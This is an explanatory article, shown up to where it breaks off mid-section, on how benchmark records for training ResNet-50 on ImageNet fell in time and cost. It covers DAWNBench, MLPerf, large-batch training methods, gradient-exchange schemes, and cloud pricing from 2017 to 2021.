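# The decline in the time and cost of training ImageNet models

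## What it means to train an ImageNet model to a fixed accuracy

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to teach computers to recognise objects. It was the standard test of image recognition during the 2010s. Training a model to a fixed accuracy means showing it the photographs repeatedly and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until it identifies objects correctly a set percentage of the time. Between 2017 and 2021, the time this took fell from days to under a minute, and the lowest recorded price fell from over $1,000 to under $5.

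The decline in training time is distinct from the decline in training cost. Anyone with enough money can shorten training by renting more chips, but the cost falls only when training needs less total chip time or when chip time gets cheaper.

### The photographs, the model and the updates

The full ImageNet collection held about 14 million images in 2014, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). Training measurements use a subset from the 2012 round of an annual competition, with 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes and 50,000 held-out photographs for checking the result. Each photograph has only one label, but a picture of a desk may show both a keyboard and a mug, so the competition let programs submit several guesses per image. Accuracy is therefore usually reported as two scores. Top-1 accuracy is the share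 of held-out images whose label is the model's first guess, and top-5 accuracy is the share whose label is among its first five.

The usual model is ResNet-50, a 50-layer network that He, Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015). Its layers are grouped into small blocks, and each block adds its input to its output, so it has to learn only a correction to the input. This made very deep networks much easier to train. ResNet-50 scored 77.15% top-1 and 93.29% top-5 accuracy with its predictions averaged over ten crops of each image. The larger ResNet-152 scored 94.29% top-5 but used about three times the computation per image.

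Training proceeds by stochastic gradient descent. The computer takes a batch of images, works out how a small change in each weight would alter the model's error on them, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. Goyal, Dollár and colleagues (2017), in *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD*, write the update as

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x \in B} \nabla l(x, w_t)$$

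where $w_t$ stands for the weights after $t$ updates, $B$ for a batch of $n$ images, $l$ for the error on one image and $\nabla l$ for its gradient, the list of slopes with respect to each weight. The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. One pass through all 1.28 million images is an epoch. With 256 images to a batch, an epoch takes 5,000 updates.

Several chips can split the images of one batch, but they have to combine their gradients before the next batch can start. With more chips, batches therefore have to be bigger to keep each chip busy. Goyal and colleagues started with a batch of 256 images on eight GPUs (graphics chips, the most common kind of accelerator for machine learning), and training took 29 hours.

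### The size of the job

Ninety epochs is a common length for a full ResNet-50 training run. The total follows by multiplication from the figure that He and colleagues give, 3.8 billion multiply-adds to pass one image through the network:

- 90 epochs × 1.28 million images = 115.2 million images
- 3.8 billion multiply-adds × 2 operations = 7.6 billion operations per image to produce a guess
- 7.6 billion × 3 = 22.8 billion operations per image, with the gradients included
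- 115.2 million × 22.8 billion ≈ 2.6 × 10¹⁸ operations

The factor of three is a rule of thumb. It assumes that the backward pass, which computes the gradients, takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. *ImageNet Training in Minutes* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) puts the total at 10¹⁸ operations, based on 7.72 billion per image, which appears to count only the forward pass. You, Zhang and colleagues estimated that the fastest supercomputer of the day, at 2 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, could finish the training in five seconds if it ran at full capacity. Including the backward pass would raise that to about thirteen seconds.

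Both totals depend on how a team trains its model. A team does less work if it reaches the target accuracy in fewer epochs or trains partly on downsized images.

### Why the finish line is an accuracy

Training speed can be measured in images per second after only a few minutes of running, but several of the changes that raise this rate also make the model learn less from each image.

Batch size shows most plainly why neither images per second nor the number of epochs is enough to choose a training setup. In *DAWNBench*, Coleman, Narayanan and colleagues trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, with batches of 32, 256 and 2,048 on a single GPU. The largest batches gave the most images per second, while the smallest needed the fewest epochs to reach the highest accuracy. A batch of 256 was the sensible compromise. It reached 93.38% accuracy, 0.43 points below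 the best result, and did so 1.9 times faster.

Larger batches can also require more epochs on ImageNet. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (Mattson, Cheng and colleagues, 2019), which sets out the industry's main training benchmark, reports that ResNet-50 needed about 64 epochs to reach the target accuracy with batches of roughly 4,000 images, but could need more than 80 with batches of 16,000, or some 30% more computation. Damage from low-precision arithmetic is harder to catch because it may not show until tens of epochs into the run. The combined effect of several speedups also can't be calculated by multiplying them. *Introducing DAWNBench* (2017), the launch post from the Stanford research project behind the first of these benchmarks, describes two techniques that each make training about three times faster on a set of handwritten digits. Someone had to run the training to the end to find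 out whether using both would make it nine times faster, and at what accuracy.

Hence the measure. Time to train is the elapsed time until the model reaches a set accuracy on held-out images. Cost to train is

$$\text{cost} = \text{hours} \times \text{number of machines} \times \text{hourly price per machine}$$

for the one run that reached the target. It leaves out failed attempts, the search for good settings and the engineers' salaries.

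Two entries in Stanford DAWN's results table show that training time can fall while cost rises. In April 2018 a team from fast.ai, a teaching and research group, reached the target accuracy on one Amazon machine with eight GPUs in 2 hours 57 minutes, for $72.40. That September a team with two of the same members used sixteen such machines and finished in 18 minutes, for $118.07. Both runs cost about $24.50 per machine-hour. The second was almost ten times faster but cost 63% more, even with five more months of software work behind it.

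### Two sets of rules

Nearly all the figures in this history come from two benchmarks. DAWNBench, Stanford's open competition, took entries from 2017 until March 2020. Its successor, MLPerf Training, is run by a consortium of companies and universities and held its first round in 2018. Entrants have much less freedom in MLPerf's "closed" division, which is meant for direct comparison, than they had in DAWNBench.

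| | DAWNBench | MLPerf Training, closed division |
|---|---|---|
| Target on ImageNet | 93% top-5 | 74.9% top-1 in the first round, 75.9% from the second |
| Model | Any | One exact version of ResNet-50 |
| Training method | Any | The reference method, with adjustable batch size and learning-rate schedule |
| Hardware and software | Any | Any, if the mathematics stays equivalent |
| Reported time | One run | Mean of five runs, less the fastest and slowest |
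| Price | Public cloud price, where there is one | None |

DAWNBench fixed the task but little else. Some entrants swapped ResNet-152 for ResNet-50, some used smaller images early in training, and some invented a new network. Prices had to be based on reserved cloud machines. Coleman and colleagues ruled out "spot" machines, which are spare capacity, because their price varies too much. Entrants could also compete on time alone, and several of the fastest did, so the record times and record prices mostly come from different runs. Mattson and colleagues complain that this freedom makes it hard to tell whether a better result reflects a better chip, better software or a better recipe. But entrants need that freedom if the aim is to find out how cheaply the job can be done by any means.

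The 93% threshold also leaves little margin for ResNet-50, the model most entrants chose. It is only 0.3 points below the ten-crop score that He and colleagues published for that model, and most entries in Stanford's table finish within a few tenths of a point above it.

MLPerf's open division, like DAWNBench, lets entrants change the model and the training method, but the well-known MLPerf times come from the closed division. In that division, timing starts when the system first touches the data. It excludes machine start-up, up to 20 minutes of preparing the model, and any one-off reformatting of the images. MLPerf's rationale is that these steps would take a trivial amount of time compared with a run on an industrial dataset. They are significant for a run that lasts under a minute, however, and someone renting the machines would presumably pay for them.

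Results from the first two MLPerf rounds aren't exactly comparable. According to MLPerf's July 2019 announcement, carried by HPCwire (2019), the second round raised the ResNet-50 target to 75.9%, which lengthens a run. It also excluded start-up time from the measurement, which shortens the measured time, and allowed LARS, a method that sets the learning rate layer by layer and works better with very large batches. Some noise remains even after averaging. *Benchmark Suite Results*, published by MLCommons, which now runs MLPerf, puts the uncertainty on image results at very roughly ±2.5%.

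MLPerf publishes the number of chips but no bill. Anyone who wants a price has to supply a rental rate afterwards.

### How well the measure holds up

After DAWNBench's first round, Coleman's group at Stanford used the entries to test the benchmark's measure, time to accuracy. The group could rerun the ImageNet entries because every team had published its code. It reported the results in Stanford DAWN's *An Analysis of DAWNBench v1, a Time-to-Accuracy Benchmark for Deep Learning*. The group was testing a benchmark it had designed, but the tests are concrete enough to judge on their merits.

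They first asked whether a team could win by submitting a lucky run. They trained the best single-server entries several times over and found that nearly all the runs reached the threshold, in similar times. The standard deviation came to less than 14% of the mean across image recognition, translation and object detection. Set against a fall of several thousandfold, from ten days to under three minutes in DAWNBench's own table, that is nothing. It matters a good deal between neighbours in the ranking: the two fastest ImageNet times that DAWNBench ever listed, 2 minutes 38 seconds and 2 minutes 43, are 3% apart, and their order probably means little. The reruns also covered single servers, whereas the records came from large clusters. Mattson, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *MLPerf Training Benchmark*, the slides of their conference talk, note that times vary more at large batch sizes, so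 the evidence of stability is thinnest where the times are shortest. (The same slides call time to train the "least bad choice" of measure.)

A second worry was that teams had tuned their models to just pass 93% on one particular set of 50,000 pictures. The Stanford group collected about 2,800 new photographs from Flickr and tested the models on those. A standard, untuned ResNet-50 got 92.2% top-5 accuracy, and the much smaller ResNet-18 got 89.5%. Six speed-optimised entries got between 91.3% and 92.6%, five of them below the standard ResNet-50. With so few pictures, each score has a standard error of about half a percentage point. The optimised models may have lost a little accuracy, but not enough to explain much of the speedup.

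The group then took one of the fast models, froze all but its last layer, and retrained that layer for three other tasks. It did about as well as a normal model on cats versus dogs and on butterflies, and 1.87% worse on the hardest task, which covered 200 kinds of bird. This is weak evidence because it comes from one model on three tasks, but it is consistent with the earlier evidence.

The choice of threshold mattered more. The group plotted the time two entries took to reach each level from 90% to 93%, and compared them with ResNet runs whose learning rate schedules it had sped up to hit 91% or 92% as early as possible. These runs reach the lower threshold sooner but may never reach the higher one. A time to 93% therefore describes a recipe built for 93%, and can't be used to infer how long 91% or 95% would have taken. DAWNBench and MLPerf times also shouldn't be plotted on one curve without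 a warning, because their targets use different accuracy metrics as well as different thresholds.

Most of the hardware's capacity went unused. The ImageNet entries on GPUs ran at as little as a tenth of the chips' peak speed, while Google's TPU, an accelerator built for this kind of work, reached 45% of its peak on ResNet-50. In fast.ai's entry, about 85% of the time went on operations that didn't use the GPU's special circuits for low-precision arithmetic, which give the chip its advertised speed. Some steps in the network also do little arithmetic per number fetched, so the chip spends them waiting for memory. If anything, this gap is a reason to prefer time to train over manufacturers' peak speeds as a measure. It also meant that software alone could still cut both time and cost.

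Communication between GPUs also slowed training. Exchanging gradients took about 18% of each epoch within a single eight-GPU server and 53% across several rented servers. In the first MLPerf round, a ResNet-50 entry on 80 servers spent 65% of its time communicating and processed images only 28 times as fast as an entry on one server. Because of its larger batches, it also needed 82 epochs instead of 63, so it reached the target accuracy only 21.6 times as fast. It therefore used 3.7 times as much machine time to train a model of the same accuracy.

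## How training time fell from a day to under a minute

In 2017, training ResNet-50 on eight GPUs took 29 hours. By March 2019 a team at Fujitsu had trained it in 75 seconds on 2,048 GPUs, and by 2021 the MLPerf record was about 14 seconds. Most of the speedup came from spreading the work over more chips, and the difficulty was keeping the model accurate.

### Splitting one batch over many chips

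The record runs used synchronous data-parallel training. Every chip holds a full copy of the network, and all the copies start with the same weights. One update then goes as follows:

1. The system divides the batch among the chips. With 256 chips and a batch of 8,192, each chip gets 32 images.
2. Each chip runs its images through its own copy and computes the gradient for them.
3. The chips exchange gradients until each one has the average over the whole batch. Engineers call this exchange an all-reduce.
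4. Each chip applies the same update to its copy, so the copies stay identical, and the next batch begins.

In synchronous training, no chip starts the next step until all have finished the current one. Asynchronous methods remove this wait, but You et al. note that they aren't reliably stable on large systems. Synchronous training also does the same calculation as a single chip processing the whole batch, which makes faults easier to trace.

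Training on more chips requires larger batches because exchanging gradients (step 3) takes the same amount of communication however few images each chip has processed. ResNet-50 has about 25 million weights, so each chip has some 100 megabytes of gradients to share for every update. If 512 chips split a batch of about 1,000 images, each chip processes only two before exchanging all 100 megabytes. With a batch of 32,000, each chip processes about 64 images between exchanges, so an epoch needs far fewer exchanges. Chips also do matrix arithmetic less efficiently when they process only a few images at a time.

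### Why large batches lost accuracy

Increasing the batch size from 256 to 8,192 images gives each update a better estimate of the gradient, but cuts the number of updates in 90 epochs from 450,000 to about 14,000. When Goyal and colleagues at Facebook used the larger batch and left the learning rate at its usual 0.1, the model's top prediction was wrong for 41.67% of held-out images, compared with 23.60% with the smaller batch.

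The obvious fix is to take longer steps, and a short calculation suggests how much longer. Suppose training starts from weights $w_0$ and takes $k$ steps, each with its own small batch. Let $g_j(w)$ be the average gradient over batch $j$ (counting from zero) when the weights are $w$. The weights end up at

$$w_k = w_0 - \eta\,\bigl[g_0(w_0) + g_1(w_1) + \dots + g_{k-1}(w_{k-1})\bigr]$$

One step on all $k$ batches at once, with a learning rate $\hat\eta$, gives

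$$w_{\text{large}} = w_0 - \frac{\hat\eta}{k}\,\bigl[g_0(w_0) + g_1(w_0) + \dots + g_{k-1}(w_0)\bigr]$$

Successive small-batch steps recompute the gradient as the weights change, while a single step on a batch $k$ times larger uses the starting weights throughout. If the gradients change little over $k$ small steps, the two results nearly agree, provided that the large step's learning rate is $k$ times higher. The linear scaling rule therefore multiplies the learning rate by the same factor as the batch size. For ResNet-50, this gives a learning rate of 0.1 × batch/256, or 3.2 at a batch of 8,192. Earlier researchers had used the rule, but they had either lost accuracy at much smaller batches or not shown that it worked across a wide range of batch sizes.

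The assumption behind the rule fails at the start of training, when the weights change fast. Goyal and colleagues therefore added a gradual warmup. The learning rate starts at 0.1 and rises by the same amount, roughly 0.004, at every update until it reaches 3.2 after five epochs, or about 780 updates. It then follows the usual schedule, falling tenfold after epochs 30, 60 and 80.

They ran each variant five times:

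| Batch | Learning rate | Warmup | Top-1 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.1 | None | 23.60% ± 0.12 |
| 8,192 | 3.2 | None | 24.84% ± 0.37 |
| 8,192 | 3.2 | 0.1 for five epochs, then a jump | 25.88% ± 0.56 |
| 8,192 | 3.2 | Gradual | 23.74% ± 0.09 |
| 8,192 | 0.57 (square-root scaling) | Gradual | 26.22% ± 0.03 |
| 16,384 | 6.4 | Gradual | 24.79% ± 0.27 |

Jumping suddenly to the full learning rate did worse than no warmup, because the error rose sharply at the jump and training never fully recovered. With gradual warmup, the large batch reached 76.26% accuracy, against 76.40% for the small batch, a gap about the size of the variation between runs.

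The recipe stopped working at a batch size between 8,192 and 16,384 images. Accuracy kept falling as batches grew, and beyond 65,536 training broke down. At 16,384 and above, the Facebook model also did worse on the photographs it was training on, so it had learned less. This is evidence against some researchers' argument that large batches lead to models that fit the training photographs but do poorly on new ones. The limit stayed about the same when the team trained on five times as many photographs.

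### One hour on 256 GPUs

With this recipe, Goyal and colleagues trained ResNet-50 in one hour on 32 servers of eight GPUs each. Ordinary Ethernet was fast enough because the gradient exchange overlapped with the computation. The backward pass works from the last layer to the first, so a server can send the last layer's gradient while its GPUs are still computing those of earlier layers. The pass took about 120 milliseconds, and moving the gradients in that time required about 15 gigabits per second, on a network that carried 50. Going from 256 images per batch on one server to 11,264 on 44 servers lengthened each update by only 12%.

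Overall the system kept about 90% of the speed that perfect scaling from eight GPUs would give. Accelerator-hours (chips multiplied by hours) show what the missing 10% cost:

- 8 GPUs × 29 hours = 232 GPU-hours
- 256 GPUs × 1 hour = 256 GPU-hours

Training time fell 29-fold, but total GPU-hours rose by a tenth, so at a fixed hourly price per GPU the one-hour run would have cost a tenth more than the longer one.

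### From an hour to 75 seconds

To go faster, teams had to get past the batch limit. You, Gitman and Ginsburg (2017), in *Large Batch Training of Convolutional Networks*, traced part of the trouble to the use of one learning rate for the whole network. They compared the size of each layer's weights with the size of its gradient in AlexNet, an older network, after one update. The ratio was about 6 for the first layer's weights and 1,345 for those of a later one. A rate that suits the later layer can throw the first one off course. Their method, LARS (layer-wise adaptive rate scaling), gives each layer $l$ its own rate,

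$$\lambda^l = \eta\,\frac{\lVert w^l \rVert}{\lVert \nabla L(w^l) \rVert}$$

where $\eta$ is now a small constant and the double bars stand for the overall size of a list of numbers. The size of a layer's step then depends on the size of its weights and no longer on the size of its gradient. With LARS, ResNet-50 reached 72.3% at a batch of about 32,000, against 73.0% at 256. (Both figures are low because the team varied the training images very little.) In *ImageNet Training in Minutes*, You and colleagues report that linear scaling and warmup alone gave only 56% at that batch size. They used LARS to finish in 20 minutes on 2,048 Intel processors.

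Smith, Kindermans and colleagues (2017) found another way round the limit in *Don't Decay the Learning Rate, Increase the Batch Size*. Training normally lowers the learning rate in stages to reduce the random noise in the updates. This noise is roughly proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size, so raising the batch size also reduces it, and training then needs fewer updates. They kept Facebook's batch of 8,192 for the first 30 epochs on half of a Google TPU pod, then doubled it and used the whole pod. The run took just under 30 minutes and reached 76.1% accuracy. A run with batches of 16,384 and a doubled learning rate from the start took 22 minutes but reached only 75.0%.

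Akiba, Suzuki and Fukuda (2017), in *Extremely Large Minibatch SGD*, used minibatches of 32,768 images by changing the opening phase of training. They started with RMSprop, which scales each weight's step according to the recent size of its gradient, and shifted smoothly to ordinary gradient descent over the early epochs. Training took 15 minutes on 1,024 GPUs at Preferred Networks, a Japanese company. The GPUs exchanged gradients in half precision, with 16 bits per number instead of 32, to save time.

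Tencent went further and did most of the computation in half precision too, which in theory doubles a chip's speed. At first this didn't work with LARS, because the layers' learning rates fell outside the range that 16 bits can represent, so the gradients vanished and training stalled. Jia, Song and colleagues solved this in *Highly Scalable Deep Learning Training System with Mixed-Precision* (2018) by converting weights and gradients to 32 bits for the LARS step and then back to 16. With a batch size of 65,536, LARS raised their accuracy from 73.2% to 76.2%.

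The method of exchanging gradients also had to change. A common method passes pieces of the gradient round a ring, which takes $2(p-1)$ steps for $p$ participants, and the pieces get smaller as the ring grows. Facebook's 32 servers instead exchanged data in pairs, with the distance between partners doubling at each step. This cut the number of steps from 62 to 10 and made the exchange three times faster. On 1,024 GPUs, a plain ring would take 2,046 steps. Tencent put the GPUs in groups of 16, had each group add up its own gradients, and ran a ring through one GPU from each group, which takes 186 steps by Jia and colleagues' formula. Tencent also combined the gradients of many small layers into one message. With both changes, ResNet-50 trained up to 11 times faster than it did with Nvidia's standard communication library on the same machines.

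Sony arranged its GPUs in a grid instead of a single ring, as Mikami, Suganuma and colleagues (2018) describe in *Massively Distributed SGD*. The GPUs in each row add up their gradients so that each holds one slice of the row's total. The GPUs in each column then combine their slices, and those in each row share the results. With 3,456 GPUs in a grid of 48 by 72, this takes 142 steps along the rows and 94 along the columns, compared with 6,910 for one ring through all of them. Sony also used label smoothing, which trains the model to be slightly less than fully certain of the correct label and helped maintain accuracy with large batches.

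Fujitsu's run on the same Japanese cluster took 74.7 seconds. Yamazaki, Kasagi and colleagues (2019), in *Yet Another Accelerated SGD*, combined LARS, warmup, label smoothing and half precision at a batch of 81,920. At that size an epoch has only 16 updates and the full run 1,440, compared with 450,000 for the small-batch run. At still larger batches accuracy fell below 74.9%, the MLPerf target at the time. Much of the remaining work went into steps that hardly matter on a small system. For example, every GPU generated the same starting weights from a shared random seed, so none had to wait for a broadcast. Even so, about 6 seconds passed before the training loop began.

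The table puts these runs side by side. Its last column is calculated from the others.

| Date | Run | Chips | Batch | Time | Top-1 accuracy | Accelerator-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | Goyal and colleagues, baseline | 8 P100 GPUs | 256 | 29 hours | 76.4% | 232 |
| June 2017 | Goyal and colleagues | 256 P100 GPUs | 8,192 | 1 hour | 76.3% | 256 |
| Nov 2017 | Smith and colleagues | Up to 256 TPUs | 8,192, then 16,384 | Under 30 min | 76.1% | Under 96 |
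| Nov 2017 | Akiba and colleagues | 1,024 P100 GPUs | 32,768 | 15 min | 74.9% | 255 |
| July 2018 | Jia and colleagues | 2,048 P40 GPUs | 65,536 | 6.6 min | 75.8% | 225 |
| Nov 2018 | Google | 1,024 TPU v3 | 32,768 | 2.2 min | 76.3% | 38 |
| Nov 2018 | Google | 1,024 TPU v3 | 65,536 | 1.8 min | 75.2% | 31 |
| 2018–19 | Mikami and colleagues | 3,456 V100 GPUs | 55,296 | 122 s | 75.3% | 117 |
| March 2019 | Yamazaki and colleagues | 2,048 V100 GPUs | 81,920 | 74.7 s | 75.1% | 42 |

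The two Google rows for 2018 come from Sony's comparison table. That table lists the 29-hour run at 75.3% accuracy, a figure from the original ResNet paper. Facebook's own baseline reached 76.4%.

Three of the runs used Nvidia P100 GPUs. Among these, going from 8 GPUs to 1,024 cut training time 116-fold and left GPU-hours almost unchanged. The later runs used fewer chip-hours, but mostly on newer chips, so the column reflects better hardware as well as better methods. Training time fell about 1,400-fold from the 29-hour run to Fujitsu's. The number of chips accounts for a factor of 256, and everything else (faster chips, lower precision, better software) for about 5.5.

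Software accounted for a meaningful part of that 5.5. Sony and Fujitsu used the same GPUs on the same cluster, yet Fujitsu needed just over a third as many GPU-hours. This may be partly because each of Fujitsu's GPUs processed 40 images between exchanges, compared with 16 for Sony's.

Some of the speedup also came from accepting lower accuracy. Codreanu, Podareanu and Saletore (2017), in *Scale out for large minibatch SGD*, warned that training times at different accuracies are not fully comparable. In their own runs with moderately large batches, ResNet-50 took 48 epochs to reach 75.5%, 64 to reach 76% and 120 to reach 77%. At that rate, giving up about a point of accuracy, as several later runs did relative to Facebook's, saves a substantial share of the training time, but nowhere near enough to explain a fall from an hour to 75 seconds.

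### The MLPerf records

MLPerf's fixed target removed most of this freedom. These were the fastest ResNet-50 times in its first three rounds:

| Round | Fastest time | Chips | Target accuracy | Accelerator-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 (v0.5) | 6.2 minutes | 640 GPUs | 74.9% | 3,968 |
| 2019 (v0.6) | 76.9 seconds | 1,024 TPU v3 | 75.9% | 1,312 |
| 2020 (v0.7) | Under 30 seconds | 4,096 TPU v3 | 75.9% | Under 2,048 |

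The drop in accelerator-minutes after 2018 reflects changes in the chips, the target and the rules. Mattson and colleagues offer a cleaner comparison of those two rounds, which were six months apart and used the same generation of hardware. Across the benchmarks common to both, the best 16-chip systems became 1.3 times faster on average, even though some targets were raised. The number of chips used for the fastest result grew 5.5-fold. The records therefore came much more from using larger machines than from using each chip better.

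The benchmark's rules also affected Google's 2019 time. *Scale MLPerf-0.6 models on Google TPU-v3 Pods* (Kumar, Bittorf and colleagues, 2019) describes a run on the same machine that took 67.1 seconds. The run needed 64 epochs instead of about 73 because it used a slightly different version of LARS and a tuned momentum setting (momentum carries part of each update over into the next). The closed division didn't allow that tuning, so the official time stayed at 76.9 seconds.

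In 2020 Google used the same type of chip and faced the same target, so the effect of adding chips is easier to see. Four times as many chips gave somewhat more than two and a half times the speed. Larger batches were part of the reason the speedup was less than fourfold. *Exploring the Limits of Concurrency in ML Training on Google TPUs* (Kumar, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reports that ResNet-50 needed 88 epochs at a batch size of about 64,000, double the 44 it needed at 4,000. Some of the roughly one thousand host servers also slowed training because they fell behind when decompressing large photographs. Storing the images uncompressed in memory raised training speed by 35%.

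Google built the 4,096-chip machine by joining four of its pods. MLPerf's "available" category requires hardware that anyone can rent or buy, while its "research" category covers prototypes and production chips assembled at a larger scale than the available systems. The machine belongs in the research category, so its time is not a record for systems that customers could order.

The record fell to about 14 seconds in 2021. MLPerf has since retired the ResNet-50 test, which is in neither its June 2025 nor its November 2025 suite. By 2021 the test probably had little left to measure, because the untimed preparation could take far longer than the timed run. Kumar and colleagues pointed out that even in 2019 the largest systems had to stop training every few seconds to check their accuracy, an overhead that ordinary training doesn't have.

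## What made the dollar cost fall

Between October 2017 and March 2020, the lowest cost of training a model to DAWNBench's target of 93% top-5 accuracy fell 150-fold, from $1,112.64 to $7.43. The table lists the main single-machine entries from Stanford DAWN. The last column is calculated as cost divided by time.

| Date | Model | Machine | Time | Cost | Implied hourly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
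| Oct 2017 | ResNet-152 | Amazon, 4 M60 GPUs | 13 days 11 h | $2,323.39 | $7.20 |
| Oct 2017 | ResNet-152 | Amazon, 8 K80 GPUs | 10 days 4 h | $1,112.64 | $4.56 |
| Jan 2018 | ResNet-50 | Amazon, 8 V100 GPUs | 14 h 38 min | $358.22 | $24.48 |
| Mar 2018 | ResNet-50 | Google, one Cloud TPU | 12 h 27 min | $82.07 | $6.60 |
| Apr 2018 | ResNet-50 | Amazon, 8 V100 GPUs | 2 h 57 min | $72.40 | $24.48 |
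| Sep 2018 | ResNet-50 | Google, one Cloud TPU | 2 h 45 min | $12.60 | $4.60 |
| Feb 2019 | ResNet-50 | Amazon, 8 V100 GPUs | 1 h 45 min | $42.66 | $24.48 |
| Apr 2019 | ResNet-50 | Microsoft, 8 V100 GPUs | 1 h 42 min | $20.89 | $12.24 |
| Aug 2019 | ResNet-50 | Lambda, 4 GTX 1080 Ti GPUs | 12 h 40 min | $19.00 | $1.50 |
| Mar 2020 | ResNet-50 | Alibaba, 8 V100 GPUs | 21 min 38 s | $7.43 | $20.61 |

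### The starting price

The Stanford group submitted both 2017 entries to give other teams something to beat. Both trained the larger ResNet-152, which is more accurate than the target requires. The first priced ResNet-50 entry cost $358.22, so the cost for that network alone fell 48-fold.

The smaller network, ResNet-50, had been public since 2015, so switching to it wasn't a technical advance. Goyal and colleagues had trained it in 29 hours on eight P100 GPUs four months before Stanford posted its entries. Google Cloud's *GPU pricing* currently lists the P100 at $1.46 an hour, so those 232 GPU-hours would cost about $340, excluding the host machine. P100s may well have cost more to rent in 2017, but $1,112.64 was probably far from the cheapest way to do the job even then. *DAWNBench v1 Deep Learning Benchmark Results* (Petrik, 2018), DAWNBench's own summary of its first round, compares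 $1,112.64 with a $58.53 ResNet-50 run and reports a 19-fold improvement, without adjusting for the change of network.

The two 2017 bills also have Amazon's hourly prices the wrong way round. The K80 run works out at exactly $4.56 an hour and the M60 run at exactly $7.20, but Amazon's list price was $7.20 for the eight-GPU K80 machine and $4.56 for the M60 machine. The M60 price comes from *New AWS G3 Instance Lineup* (2017), a blog post from that July about renting GPUs to crack passwords, and AWS (2018) lists the same price a year later. The K80 price comes from *Analysis of Distributed Deep Learning in the Cloud* (2022) and is half the $14.40 that the blog post gives for a machine with sixteen K80 GPUs.

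Someone swapped either the prices or the machine names. A price swap seems more likely, because the run labelled with twice as many GPUs was also faster. With the prices corrected, the K80 run costs $1,756.80 and the M60 run $1,471.48. The slower run is then cheaper, and the fall to $7.43 is 198-fold instead of 150-fold. The error doesn't affect the 48-fold figure for ResNet-50, which is a good reason to prefer that figure.

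### Same chips, same price, lower bill

The January 2018 run came from DIUx, a technology office of the US Defense Department. Thirteen months later a GE Healthcare engineer trained the same network on the same type of Amazon machine, at the same $24.48 an hour, for $42.66:

- January 2018: 14.63 hours × $24.48 = $358.22
- February 2019: 1.74 hours × $24.48 = $42.66

The hardware and its price hadn't changed, so the whole 8.4-fold saving came from software and training methods. Alibaba's machine also has eight V100s, although with more memory, so the same comparison can be made for the full 48-fold fall in cost. Training time fell 40.6-fold and the hourly price fell 1.19-fold.

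Training time depends on how many epochs a run needs and how long each one takes. *ImageNet in 18 minutes for the masses*, a slide deck about the sixteen-machine run of 2018, reports that the DIUx software processed about 2,000 images a second. At that speed, 14 hours 38 minutes is enough for roughly 82 epochs. By the summer, the same group of engineers could run 33 epochs on one machine in under two hours. They needed 40% as many epochs, and each took about a third as long.

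Some of the fall also depended on the V100 itself, because the later software used a part of the chip that had been idle. Feldman (2017), in *Amazon is First Cloud Provider to Launch V100 GPU Instances*, gives the V100 a peak of 15.7 trillion operations a second in ordinary single precision and 125 trillion on its tensor cores, circuits introduced with the V100 that multiply numbers in half precision. According to the slides, the later software processed 5,800 full-size images a second on eight GPUs. At 22.8 billion operations per image, that is 16.5 trillion operations a second for each GPU, which is above the single-precision peak and would have been impossible without half precision. The DIUx run needed only about 5.7 trillion.

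The same figures show why moving to newer hardware did little for the bill at first. A K80 board holds two GPUs and does 8.7 trillion single-precision operations a second, according to Feldman (2016). In trillions of operations a second per dollar of hourly rent:

- K80 machine: 34.8 ÷ $7.20 = 4.8
- V100 machine, single precision: 125.6 ÷ $24.48 = 5.1
- V100 machine, tensor cores: 1,000 ÷ $24.48 = 41

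A customer who moved from K80s to V100s and kept the old software would have finished sooner and paid about the same. This comparison uses peak speeds, which no real run reaches, but the contrast is large enough to hold at actual speeds too.

Alibaba's last step is harder to explain. To get through 33 epochs in 21 minutes 38 seconds, the machine would have had to average 32,500 images a second, nearly double the 17,000 in the slides for the smallest images on eight V100s. Alibaba must have needed fewer epochs, used still smaller images or had much faster code. Stanford's table lists only the company's own acceleration software as the reason, so how much each of the three contributed is unknown.

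### What fast.ai changed

More is known about the $72.40 entry because fast.ai explained its methods. The most important was progressive resizing, which means training on small images first and larger ones later. Howard (2018) reasons in *Training Imagenet in 3 hours for USD 25* that a model can learn roughly what cats and dogs look like from small pictures and needs detail only to tell one breed from another. Halving an image's width and height leaves a quarter of the pixels, so the network processes it about four times as fast.

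Lambda's *Reproduce Fast.ai/DIUx imagenet18 with a Titan RTX server* includes an epoch-by-epoch log from a rerun of a later version on eight GPUs of a different type. The first 13 of the 27 epochs used images 128 pixels across and took 31 minutes, about a fifth of the total time. Top-5 accuracy had reached 81.9% by then. The next 12 epochs used images of the usual 224 pixels, took 83 minutes and raised accuracy to 91.5%. The last two used 288 pixels, took 28 minutes and raised it to just over 93%.

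Most of that final gain came in a single epoch, when accuracy jumped from 91.5% to 93.0%. The jump came from larger images and a change in how the model was tested. The standard test crops each photograph to a square and discards the edges, while fast.ai's version kept the photograph's rectangular shape. Howard (2018), in *Now anyone can train Imagenet in 18 minutes*, reports that this alone cut the time needed to reach 93% by 23%. The change is sensible because the edges often contain part of the object, but it raises measured accuracy without changing what the model has learned.

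Fast.ai also changed the learning rate. Leslie Smith of the US Naval Research Laboratory had found that some networks train five to ten times faster if the rate climbs slowly to a very high value while momentum falls, an effect he called super-convergence. This worked well for fast.ai on the tiny images of CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet very high rates left the model short of 93%, and the team turned to progressive resizing instead. The later version still raised and then lowered the rate. In Lambda's rerun, the rate doubled over the first seven epochs, then fell to an eighth of its peak by the thirteenth. Following Tencent, the team also stopped shrinking the weights in certain layers that only rescale the data, which saved another couple of epochs.

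The third factor was half precision. Nvidia had published a demonstration of how to train on ImageNet this way, and fast.ai added the technique to its software library.

### Google's chip, and the price of an hour

After the competition closed, Google added fast.ai's methods to its own ResNet-50 code, which ran on quite different hardware. *Cloud TPU now offers preemptible pricing and global availability* (Saeta, 2018) reports that training time on one Cloud TPU fell from 8.9 hours to 3.5. This is better evidence for the methods than the Amazon entries, because both times are for the same chip and a rival team did the work.

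It also helps to break down the fall from $82.07 to $12.60 on Google's chip:

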